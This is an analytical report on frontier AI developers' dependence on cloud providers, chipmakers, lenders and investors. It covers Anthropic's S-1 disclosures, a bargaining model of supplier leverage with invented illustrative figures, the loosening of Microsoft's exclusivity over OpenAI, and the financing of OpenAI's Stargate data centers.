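# How frontier AI developers reduce the leverage of suppliers, lenders and investors

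## How suppliers and funders can constrain an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of computing capacity ("compute"). Most developers own too little of it and rent the rest from cloud companies, which run data centers full of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations). Developers also need shareholders and lenders to fund them, and insurers to carry part of the risk. Any of these parties can decline to do business with a developer. A party has third-party leverage if the developer would rather change its behavior than lose what that party provides.

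People who work on AI safety care about this leverage because a supplier could use it to obtain safety measures. For example, a cloud company might rent a large cluster only to developers who let outsiders test their models, and a lender might write the same term into a loan. The supplier would then be an intermediary, a private firm between regulator and developer that checks or enforces rules, much as banks check their customers for money laundering. This works only while the developer cannot easily go elsewhere, and developers have been making it easier to switch. Some have taken over a stage of production that they used to buy from others, which is called vertical integration, and some have found more suppliers or new sources of money.

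Developers can reduce their suppliers' leverage without having safety conditions in mind. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the relationships among 25 leading firms in the industry, covering 300 pairs. He tentatively attributed the close ties between stages of the supply chain to factors such as the wish to secure compute for large training runs, high transaction costs in research and a desire for secrecy. A developer that acts on these commercial motives still reduces its suppliers' leverage.

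### The chain and what each link could withhold

| Link | What it provides | What it could withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs, or help with a custom chip | The newest chips, or a place in the queue for them |
| Foundry | Manufacture of chips that other companies design, above all by TSMC in Taiwan | Production slots |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the accelerator | Deliveries, without which the accelerator is useless |
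| Data center | Buildings, cooling and network connections | A lease, an extension or a renewal |
| Power | Electricity and a connection to the grid | The connection, or a larger load |
| Cloud | Working accelerators for rent | New capacity, or access to existing capacity |
| Equity | Money in exchange for part-ownership | The next round of money, and votes |
| Debt | Loans and bonds | New credit, or leniency after a missed payment |
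| Insurance | Payment for specified losses | Cover, or cover for harm done by AI |

These refusals take effect at very different speeds. A cloud company can close an account immediately. A foundry's refusal takes effect when the next generation of chips is due, and the installed chips keep running in the meantime. A shareholder has already handed over the money, so they can only vote, if their shares allow it, and decide whether to invest again. Foundries and memory makers are the classic chokepoints, which are stages with so few providers that one refusal stops or delays the buyer.

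In October 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually full account of its dependencies in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and it named its dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability. The article also covers electricity, water and the risk of default under financing agreements. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy cloud compute at $475 billion or more. Much of that is in minimum purchase commitments, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

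One firm often has several roles in a developer's business. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic and has put $8.0 billion into its convertible notes. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, also describes an Amazon credit facility that opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers and also compete with those models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put the share of Anthropic's 2025 sales that passed through those two companies at 47%. Chip companies have also moved into finance. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, described Nvidia as backstopping debt vehicles that let OpenAI build, with OpenAI buying Nvidia's chips in return.

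The financial links look weaker than the physical ones, at least in Anthropic's case. Google and Amazon will hold Class N shares, which carry no votes (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). One special share, which belongs to the founders' company, carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic also warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry together, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), so an insurer gains little leverage by threatening to withhold that cover. The threat has some force for smaller losses, mostly where a lender, a customer or a law requires the developer to carry insurance.

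### Four roles for compute providers

The most developed proposal for using one of these links is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that compute providers should have legal obligations to help govern frontier AI and sets out four roles for them.

As a securer, the provider protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and infrastructure from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used how much compute. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and whether the customer's declarations match what the machines are doing. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off compute when a customer breaks the rules. For instance, it could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

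Providers can already do much of this. They keep usage records for billing, and they can estimate the compute available to a customer by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the rental time and an assumed rate of use. Telling training apart from other work is harder. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in research settings, but they caution that a 5% error rate may be far too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. Providers cannot currently check which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. So a condition such as "no large run without notice to the government" is much easier to police than "no run on dangerous biological data".

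Closing a cloud account is routine, and providers can do it on their own initiative by adding safety terms to their terms of service. This matters because the legal side of the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud* has lost ground. The paper's case study, Executive Order 14110, called for American providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but it was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

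Heim and colleagues count a developer that owns its data centers as a compute provider, and insist that it should not escape the rules by labelling its usage internal or by failing to call itself a customer. Such a developer would still have no independent enforcer, since a company has little reason to cut off its own training run. The paper therefore suggests whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for in-house compute, but leaves much of the design to later work.

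*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, so the refusal would come from chip suppliers rather than cloud providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the four roles to inference, the running of finished models, because the same providers handle both training and inference. It also cites Alexander's objection that once anyone can download capable open-weight models, deployment no longer depends on a handful of clouds. The objection is a good one for models already released, but it has less force for training, because a developer still needs a huge cluster to train its next model.

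### When a threat works

Having the technical means to cut a developer off does not get a provider very far if the developer can shrug and move. A simple bargaining model makes the conditions explicit. Suppose a cloud company tells a developer to accept a safety condition or lose its capacity. Let

- C be what the condition costs the developer in tests, delays and lost sales;
- S be the one-off cost of moving, such as adapting software to different chips;
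- D be the monthly loss while capacity is missing;
- T be the number of months the developer needs to replace that capacity.

Refusing costs S + D × T, so the developer accepts if

C ≤ S + D × T.

The right-hand side measures how bad the developer's outside option is. The outside option is the best the developer can do if the deal falls through. The example below applies this to two conditions, one that costs $2 billion and one that costs $8 billion. All the figures are invented.

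| Situation | S ($bn) | D ($bn a month) | T (months) | Most the developer will bear ($bn) | $2bn condition | $8bn condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One supplier, slow replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 | accepts | refuses |
| One supplier, quick replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | refuses | refuses |
| Five equal suppliers, one withdraws | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.7 | refuses | refuses |
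| Five equal suppliers, all withdraw | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 | accepts | refuses |

In the second row the developer has an alternative nearly ready, perhaps a half-finished data center of its own, and the cheap condition fails along with the expensive one. The third row gets to the same place by another route. Replacement is as slow as ever, but each supplier holds only a fifth of the capacity, so a single withdrawal costs the developer a fifth as much per month. (The true loss may be smaller still, because the developer would give up its least valuable work first.)

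Whether a D of $1 billion is realistic depends partly on how much compute Anthropic would lose. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, thezvi reports, or $5.6 billion a month, and losing all its compute would put most of that at risk. Losing only some of its compute might reduce revenue very little at first, because if the chips are interchangeable, Anthropic could protect its customers by postponing research. In the first half of the year, by Kahn's figures, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. The damage would then come later, as a delayed model and perhaps a lost lead, and would be hard to estimate in dollars.

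The fourth row shows why suppliers facing a developer with many providers would have to act together. Doing so may even give them more power than a single supplier had, since the developer must now find capacity outside all five firms. If that took twelve months, the limit would rise to $12.5 billion, enough to impose the $8 billion condition as well. But a joint refusal is hard to sustain because any supplier that abandons it gains the business the others turned away. Agreements among competitors also raise antitrust problems. Heim and colleagues suggest that even sharing details of customers' training runs could create antitrust problems for providers.

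A law that binds every supplier avoids this problem. If the next provider must impose the same condition, a developer that switches incurs S + D × T and still incurs C. The developer will accept the condition unless it stops work or finds a country without the rule.

A developer can blunt one supplier's refusal by openly spreading its orders among a few suppliers. Hiding a training run is much harder. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten large providers to keep it below a well-chosen reporting threshold, which is hardly practical. A developer might also stay with its supplier and cheat, so complying with the supplier's condition has to cost less than evading it, where the cost of evasion includes wasted computing and the expected penalty.

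So far we have assumed that the supplier will carry out its threat. The threat is credible only if enforcing the condition is worth more to the supplier than the profit it would give up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a contract will bring the supplier $3 billion in profit and that enforcement is worth $1 billion to it in avoided fines and protected reputation. The supplier will back down, and a developer that can see this will refuse the condition. In a chip shortage, the same supplier might rent the machines to someone else within weeks and lose only $0.2 billion, which would make the threat credible. A shortage also lengthens T, which further strengthens the supplier's position. If the developer is unsure whether the supplier will follow through, it will multiply the cost of refusal by the probability that the supplier does. In the first row of the table, that probability has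 to be at least 31% before the developer accepts even the $2 billion condition.

Large contracts discourage suppliers from cutting off a developer. Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud regardless of usage, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A supplier that ended a contract of that size would lose years of income, might owe damages, and would reduce the value of any stake it held in the developer. It has far more leverage to insist on safety terms before signing or at renewal.

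A supplier that competes with the developer may lose little by enforcing a condition, and may even profit from it. Reuters reported that Anthropic told investors its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute. A rival's threat is easy to believe, but it is harder to judge whether its condition has much to do with safety.

### Where the leverage goes

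A developer escapes a supplier's leverage when it lowers S, D or T enough that the supplier's threat no longer changes the developer's decision.

Suppliers and funders can lose their leverage entirely, so that none of them could impose a significant condition on the developer, but this is probably rarer than it sounds. Alphabet, Google's parent, designs frontier chips, runs a frontier cloud and owns a frontier AI lab, yet in Aguirre's 2024 map it neither manufactures its chips nor makes the lithography machines that print them. Suppliers can more easily lose the ability to act quickly. A developer that leaves the cloud for its own data center may still depend on a foundry, but the foundry cannot stop a training run already under way.

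The leverage can also pass to another private party. A developer that borrows to build its own data center depends on a lender instead of a cloud company. The lender may have considerable power over the developer's next data center but not know what happens inside the current one, so a condition that a cloud company could have checked from its own records would now need an inspector.

Leverage can also pass to a state, which may own the fund that supplies the money or control the license needed to ship the chips across a border. In the bargaining model, states differ from companies because lost margin seldom deters them and they can bind many suppliers at once. They can also act quickly. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes Jan Karstens of the automation company Avantra, who recalled that when Anthropic was ordered in the summer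 of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models, it could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone.

A state may also want something quite different from what safety advocates want. The US government used its leverage to try to get Anthropic to drop restrictions on its models and allow any lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, Nolan reports, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

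## Microsoft and OpenAI: the end of an exclusive supplier

From 2019, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its compute and most of its outside money. Since April 2026, it has been free to buy from and sell through any cloud company. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in stages and received something in return each time.

### From sole supplier to one of several

OpenAI changed clouds easily when it was small. In 2016 it ran its research on Amazon's cloud and then moved to Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Microsoft's executives decided in 2017 that a project to beat professional video-game players would cost them too much, OpenAI took it to Google. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, quotes Microsoft technology chief Kevin Scott complaining that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

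In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. According to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire cites, "major decisions" such as a merger or a change of corporate structure needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could veto them.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the companies' contracts in a merger decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). By 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure. Microsoft also held an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. So Microsoft could keep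 OpenAI off every other cloud, for both training and sales, without having a seat on OpenAI's board.

In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft declined to supply (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also approved extra outside capacity, mainly for research and training, which allowed for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others. In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, stayed exclusive to Azure.

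The next change cost OpenAI much more. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose beside profit. A financing round led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025, and a Microsoft executive testified that the 2019 veto covered it. In the settlement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, Microsoft received

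- a stake of roughly 27%, valued at about $135 billion;
- a promise to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services;
- rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, but OpenAI's API would stay on Azure until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. It has also widened its choice of chips by agreeing to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.

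The remaining exclusivity soon got in the way of a further $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. Microsoft considered legal action over it, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The companies renegotiated instead, and on April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the terms that appear to be still in force:

| Subject | Terms since April 2026 |
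| --- | --- |
| Sales | OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud; they ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
| License | Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032, no longer exclusively |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue through 2030, at the old percentage, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | None |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its sales, including those on rival clouds, according to The Irish Times. The Information reported that the payments are capped at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales. The payments no longer end if OpenAI achieves AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company gave up exclusivity in return for certainty.

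### What Microsoft used its power for

Most of the documented demands were commercial. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that in 2022 Altman told her the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. In 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA did not publish the reason, so this is weaker evidence. It found more generally that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with Microsoft's own commercial objectives.

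Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they set up in 2021, according to Microsoft's response to the UK government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to go through a review before its first release or further deployment. Microsoft reported that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. As described, the arrangement is close to what advocates of third-party leverage want, since an investor and supplier takes part in deciding whether a model is ready.

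The board apparently failed to restrain Microsoft itself. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's account is second-hand, and the episode is less well supported than those documented in court exhibits or by the CMA. If the account is accurate, Microsoft skipped a check that OpenAI wanted to respect. This is a general problem with using a cloud company as an intermediary when it also sells the developer's models, because the company has its own reasons to hurry a release.

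Microsoft's best-documented intervention came after November 17, 2023, when the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft was told less than an hour before the announcement. Over the weekend it prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and his colleagues, and it estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday evening it announced that it had hired Altman. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By Tuesday night he was back, and most of the old board was leaving.

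Microsoft gave OpenAI's employees an excellent alternative to staying, so the board risked losing the whole company if it stood firm. Neither the CMA nor GeekWire reports that Microsoft threatened to withhold compute. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organized the petition.

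Microsoft also commented on candidates for the new board. In text messages that GeekWire later obtained with most of the names restored, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he objected because of their ties to competitors. Microsoft's influence had limits. Larry Summers joined the board although Microsoft's president had called him too risky, and Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Asked why none of the candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

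That answer is hard to reconcile with a safety motive for the intervention. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling them beforehand, which McCauley called "extremely concerning". Microsoft's pressure helped to replace directors who wanted closer oversight.

Microsoft had another opportunity to seek safety terms in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent and had a deadline to meet. The published settlement contains very little about safety. It makes Microsoft's rights over models built after AGI subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", but doesn't define the guardrails. It also sets compute thresholds for models that Microsoft might build toward AGI with OpenAI's technology, but these limit Microsoft rather than OpenAI. The expert panel provided some outside oversight, although its job was to settle when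 certain commercial rights would end. None of the companies' three statements on the revisions of 2025 and 2026 mentions the Deployment Safety Board. The full contracts are confidential, so they may contain safety terms that the companies have not announced.

### Which terms of the bargain changed

In the bargaining model, the most a developer will bear is S + D × T, where S is the cost of moving, D is the monthly loss, and T is the number of months needed to replace the capacity. Exclusivity gave Microsoft leverage mainly by raising T. Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI by delivering new machines slowly, without switching anything off, because the contract kept OpenAI from buying them elsewhere. In early 2023, Altman texted Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people. That shortage may have been entirely unintentional, but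 it suggests how much a deliberate delay could have hurt OpenAI.

The contracts also affected S. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, examined this partnership and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. It found that the agreements required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud, and warned that exclusivity terms and technical barriers could make switching harder. OpenAI's moves between clouds before 2019 suggest that the exclusivity terms mattered more than the technical barriers in its case, though its systems have grown enormously since.

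The table below follows the four contracts. S stays at $0.5 billion and all the figures are invented, so only their direction means anything.

| Contract | OpenAI's alternatives | D ($bn a month) | T (months) | Most OpenAI would bear ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | None without Microsoft's consent | 1.0 | 12 | 12.5 |
| January 2025 | Outside capacity, mainly for training | 1.0 | 9 | 9.5 |
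| October 2025 | Any supplier for new capacity, except for the API | 0.7 | 6 | 4.7 |
| April 2026 | Any cloud for everything | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

D barely changes in January 2025, because permission to use other data centers has little effect until they are built. It falls later, as other suppliers take over part of the work. The April 2026 terms reduce it again by letting OpenAI serve customers from other clouds if Azure is unavailable.

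In every row of the table, OpenAI would accept a safety condition that costs it $2 billion if it were certain that Microsoft would carry out its threat. The minimum probability of Microsoft following through that would make OpenAI accept was 16% under the 2023 contract and is 80% under the current one.

Microsoft was never in a comfortable position to carry out a threat against OpenAI. Nadella testified that investing in OpenAI had meant "taking a massive dependency" on it, as Microsoft diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams. Losing OpenAI would have left Microsoft without the models it was building its products on. Its license to those models until 2032 has reduced this worry, because Microsoft can now quarrel with OpenAI about compute and still sell the models. But OpenAI's $250 billion purchase commitment gives Microsoft far more income to lose.

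### How much leverage is left

Microsoft arguably still has a strong hold on OpenAI, primarily through Azure. OpenAI's promised purchases there are more than six times the size of its $38 billion contract with Amazon, and moving that much work at short notice would be extremely difficult while accelerators are scarce. Citing Microsoft's annual filing, Prior (2026) reports in the Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still awaiting $6.0 billion of payments when the year ended. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI by insisting on prompt payment or by giving other customers new machines first. It also remains a major channel to business customers, and OpenAI's products still have to appear on Azure first.

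Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI looks less useful than its size suggests. Microsoft's executive testified that before the conversion, the company's only voting rights were approval rights over major decisions. The October statement does not mention whether Microsoft kept any such veto in the new corporation. A veto could matter a great deal at the next restructuring or merger, but without one, the stake mainly gives Microsoft a reason to avoid harming OpenAI.

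The case that Microsoft has lost its leverage rests largely on its response in 2026, when OpenAI planned to sell through Amazon. Microsoft believed this might breach their contract and hosted much of OpenAI's compute, but it chose to negotiate rather than press a legal claim. In return, it no longer has to pass on 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, and it no longer risks losing its revenue share if AGI is declared. But it could not, or would not, keep OpenAI off a rival's cloud, which had been the most valuable benefit of exclusivity. Cutting off OpenAI now would put about $2 billion of monthly revenue at risk, along with the value of Microsoft's own shares.

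The second case seems stronger for any condition that OpenAI would seriously resist. Microsoft could probably still get a minor concession, such as outside testing of models before they launch on Azure, if it asked while negotiating new capacity. But it could no longer hold up OpenAI's training or sales everywhere by refusing its own machines, and none of the newer suppliers has the exclusivity that once made this possible. The fixed dates in the published terms do not help Microsoft much either. OpenAI's revenue-share payments end in 2030 and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models expires in 2032, and by then Microsoft may be the one asking for an extension.

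## Stargate: OpenAI sets out to own data centers and leases them

While OpenAI was loosening its contract with Microsoft, it also tried to supply its own computing capacity. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a joint venture with the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The partners planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers, and OpenAI aimed to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, about as much power as New York City draws at its summer peak. If OpenAI had owned those sites, no cloud company or landlord could have shut it out of them. By late 2026 it had contracted for far more than 10 gigawatts, nearly all of it in data centers that other companies were building.

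### From ownership to leases

The partners reportedly disagreed about who should control the sites, and lenders reportedly refused to finance data centers that OpenAI would own. Tom's Hardware describes the result as OpenAI taking control of the hardware because it could not finance the buildings. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* attributes the lenders' caution to frontier labs' lack of the decades-long contracts and credit standing that cheap infrastructure loans require, even if the labs have strong demand and fast-growing revenue. A bank that finances a building over 20 years wants a tenant who will still be paying in year 15, and OpenAI has little history to show that it will be. Nvidia has an interest in this explanation because it sells a solution to the financing problem.

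OpenAI settled for choosing the design of data centers it leases. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a lease for a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County, Texas, from SB Energy, a power and data-center developer that SoftBank controls. SB Energy builds the data center to OpenAI's design and operates it. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy as part of the deal. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that Sachin Katti, whom OpenAI hired from Intel to run its infrastructure, is responsible for developing designs so that future deals follow OpenAI's hardware requirements.

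A data center design gives OpenAI leverage because OpenAI can take it to another developer. If several developers can build to the same plans, S, the one-off cost of moving, falls for every site OpenAI has yet to commission. S falls little for a site already running, because OpenAI would still have to find another building with enough electricity.

OpenAI has also changed what it means by Stargate. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, uses the name for the company's long-term effort to obtain compute with a range of partners. It also claims that OpenAI has passed the 10-gigawatt goal almost three years early. The goal was to secure capacity, and most of what OpenAI had secured did not exist yet. In the same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found 0.6 gigawatts running, all in Abilene, Texas.

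### Who owns what

Epoch AI used satellite images, filings and announcements to track seven US sites up to April 17, 2026. The table adds later company statements about Milam County and an eighth site, in Pike County, Ohio. The table is based partly on the assumption that Oracle, as the cloud provider, runs the computers it owns.

| Site and planned power | Developer of the buildings | Owner of the computers | Operator | Power source | Latest reported status |
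| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas (1.2 GW) | Crusoe | Oracle | Oracle | On-site gas, grid | 0.6 GW running in April; the rest due by September |
| Shackelford County, Texas (2.0 GW) | Vantage | Oracle | Oracle | On-site gas | First building due in late 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (2.2 GW) | STACK | Oracle | Oracle | On-site gas | Foundations in April; due in late 2028 |
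| Milam County, Texas (1.2 GW) | SB Energy | SoftBank, under plans from 2025 | SB Energy | Mostly new on-site supply | First building due by October; none running in early September |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (1.3 GW) | Vantage | Oracle | Oracle | Grid | Foundations in April; due in late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan (1.4 GW) | Related Digital | Oracle | Oracle | Grid | Foundations in April; due in late 2028 |
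| Lordstown, Ohio (under 0.3 GW) | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Not announced | Grid | Some land cleared in April; no completion date |
| Pike County, Ohio (10 GW) | SB Energy, which will own them | Not announced | SB Energy for the buildings, OpenAI for the computers | New gas plants, grid | Leases signed in August; first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

Oracle's computers account for more than four-fifths of the planned power at the first seven sites. Oracle is therefore a much more direct successor to Microsoft than any landlord. Oracle can keep usage records and cut off access, as Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to do, whereas a landlord who owns only the building sees mainly how much electricity the tenant uses.

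Converge Digest put Oracle's part of Stargate at up to 4.5 gigawatts and more than $300 billion over five years, or about $60 billion a year. Oracle has to pay for the chips before OpenAI pays to use them. It can borrow to cover the gap, but then its lenders have a say in how fast it builds, and it becomes very reluctant to lose OpenAI, whose payments service the debt. Or it can ask customers to pay in advance. Oracle would then borrow less and have less to lose in a dispute, while the customer would have more to lose because Oracle would already have its money. Prepayment would therefore give Oracle somewhat more leverage over OpenAI than borrowing would.

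OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since joined Crusoe, the developer, on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. While data centers are scarce, a developer that can find another tenant this easily has little to fear from losing OpenAI, at least before a lease is signed.

### The Ohio lease

The largest of these projects is on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease there. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the length of the lease as ten years, but Nvidia also says 20. The "10 gigawatts" in descriptions of the campus refers to the planned power generation, which leaves about 8 gigawatts for the computers.

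SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI starts paying for each part only when SB Energy finishes it, and construction runs through 2032. The deal consists of 17 leases, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. The tenant of the first building is Vela I Holdings, an OpenAI affiliate, according to Perera's (2026) review of the amended registration statement SB Energy filed in November. Another OpenAI company guarantees the rent.

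OpenAI is an unusually powerful tenant of SB Energy because it owns part of the company. Besides its $500 million investment, OpenAI holds warrants (rights to acquire shares on set terms) that SB Energy valued at $5.5 billion at the end of June. They vest in stages after SB Energy goes public, if its market value reaches certain levels. Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* reports that SB Energy had no data center in operation when it filed for its listing and called itself "substantially dependent" on OpenAI. Perera adds that all of SB Energy's signed data-center leases are with related parties, and that the company warned investors its board could face conflicts of interest when enforcing its rights against a related tenant.

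OpenAI's promise to pay was still not enough to finance the campus. SB Energy told investors that its ability to raise the money also depended significantly on Nvidia, which agreed to provide a residual value guarantee. Such a guarantee covers part of an asset's lost value if the tenant fails. Rich Hossfeld, SB Energy's co-chief executive, told CNBC that Nvidia's involvement helped the company get investment-grade financing. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on the other 3.75 (Nvidia, 2026).

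### When Nvidia would have to pay

Nvidia's commitments for the first 4.25 gigawatts cannot exceed $105 billion in total. Perera counts nine buildings under this cap, which works out at just under $12 billion each. Nvidia (2026) filed the standard form of the guarantee with its quarterly report on August 26. It blacked out many figures and time limits, but the order of events is clear:

1. SB Energy finishes a building and it meets the agreed tests of readiness. Until then Nvidia does not owe the main payment. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, Perera writes, which begins on January 31, 2028.
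2. OpenAI's affiliate misses a payment. SB Energy must notify both the tenant and Nvidia, and Nvidia may pay on the tenant's behalf to keep the lease alive. It has no duty to do so.
3. If the payment is still missing after these grace periods, or if the tenant becomes insolvent, SB Energy can call on the guarantee. It must have the right to end the lease and actually intend to end it.
4. Nvidia gets time to verify the claim and makes certain payments in the meantime.
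5. Nvidia chooses what happens to the building. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have the building put up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also postpone the choice for up to a year while it keeps making payments.
6. If a covered loss remains, Nvidia pays it up to the cap. If it has taken over the lease, it pays the rent instead. SB Energy must meanwhile pursue OpenAI's parent guarantee and any insurance for lost rent.

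Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia has guaranteed a building's value at $12 billion, OpenAI defaults, and SB Energy can sell the building for only $8 billion. Under a simple residual value guarantee, Nvidia would owe the $4 billion difference. Nvidia redacted the actual formula, so the real sum could differ.

The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares the arrangement to a car lease in which someone guarantees the car's value at the end of the lease. The comparison describes the main payment well, but the headline goes slightly too far, because Nvidia says its support also includes defined portions of the lease and power payments. Nvidia may try to recover what it pays from OpenAI, but that right would be worth least if OpenAI were bankrupt, which is one of the two events that trigger the guarantee.

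By November 17, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees, according to Perera. But it had paid $1.5 billion for future shares in SB Energy, at 10% below the price in any public offering. It will buy roughly another $1.5 billion of shares at full price if SB Energy raises at least that much by selling new shares.

### What Nvidia gets in return

Nvidia's main gain from the guarantee is that the campus must use only Nvidia's computing equipment for at least 20 years. OpenAI can still buy AMD's chips or use the chip it is designing with Broadcom, but it will have to install them elsewhere.

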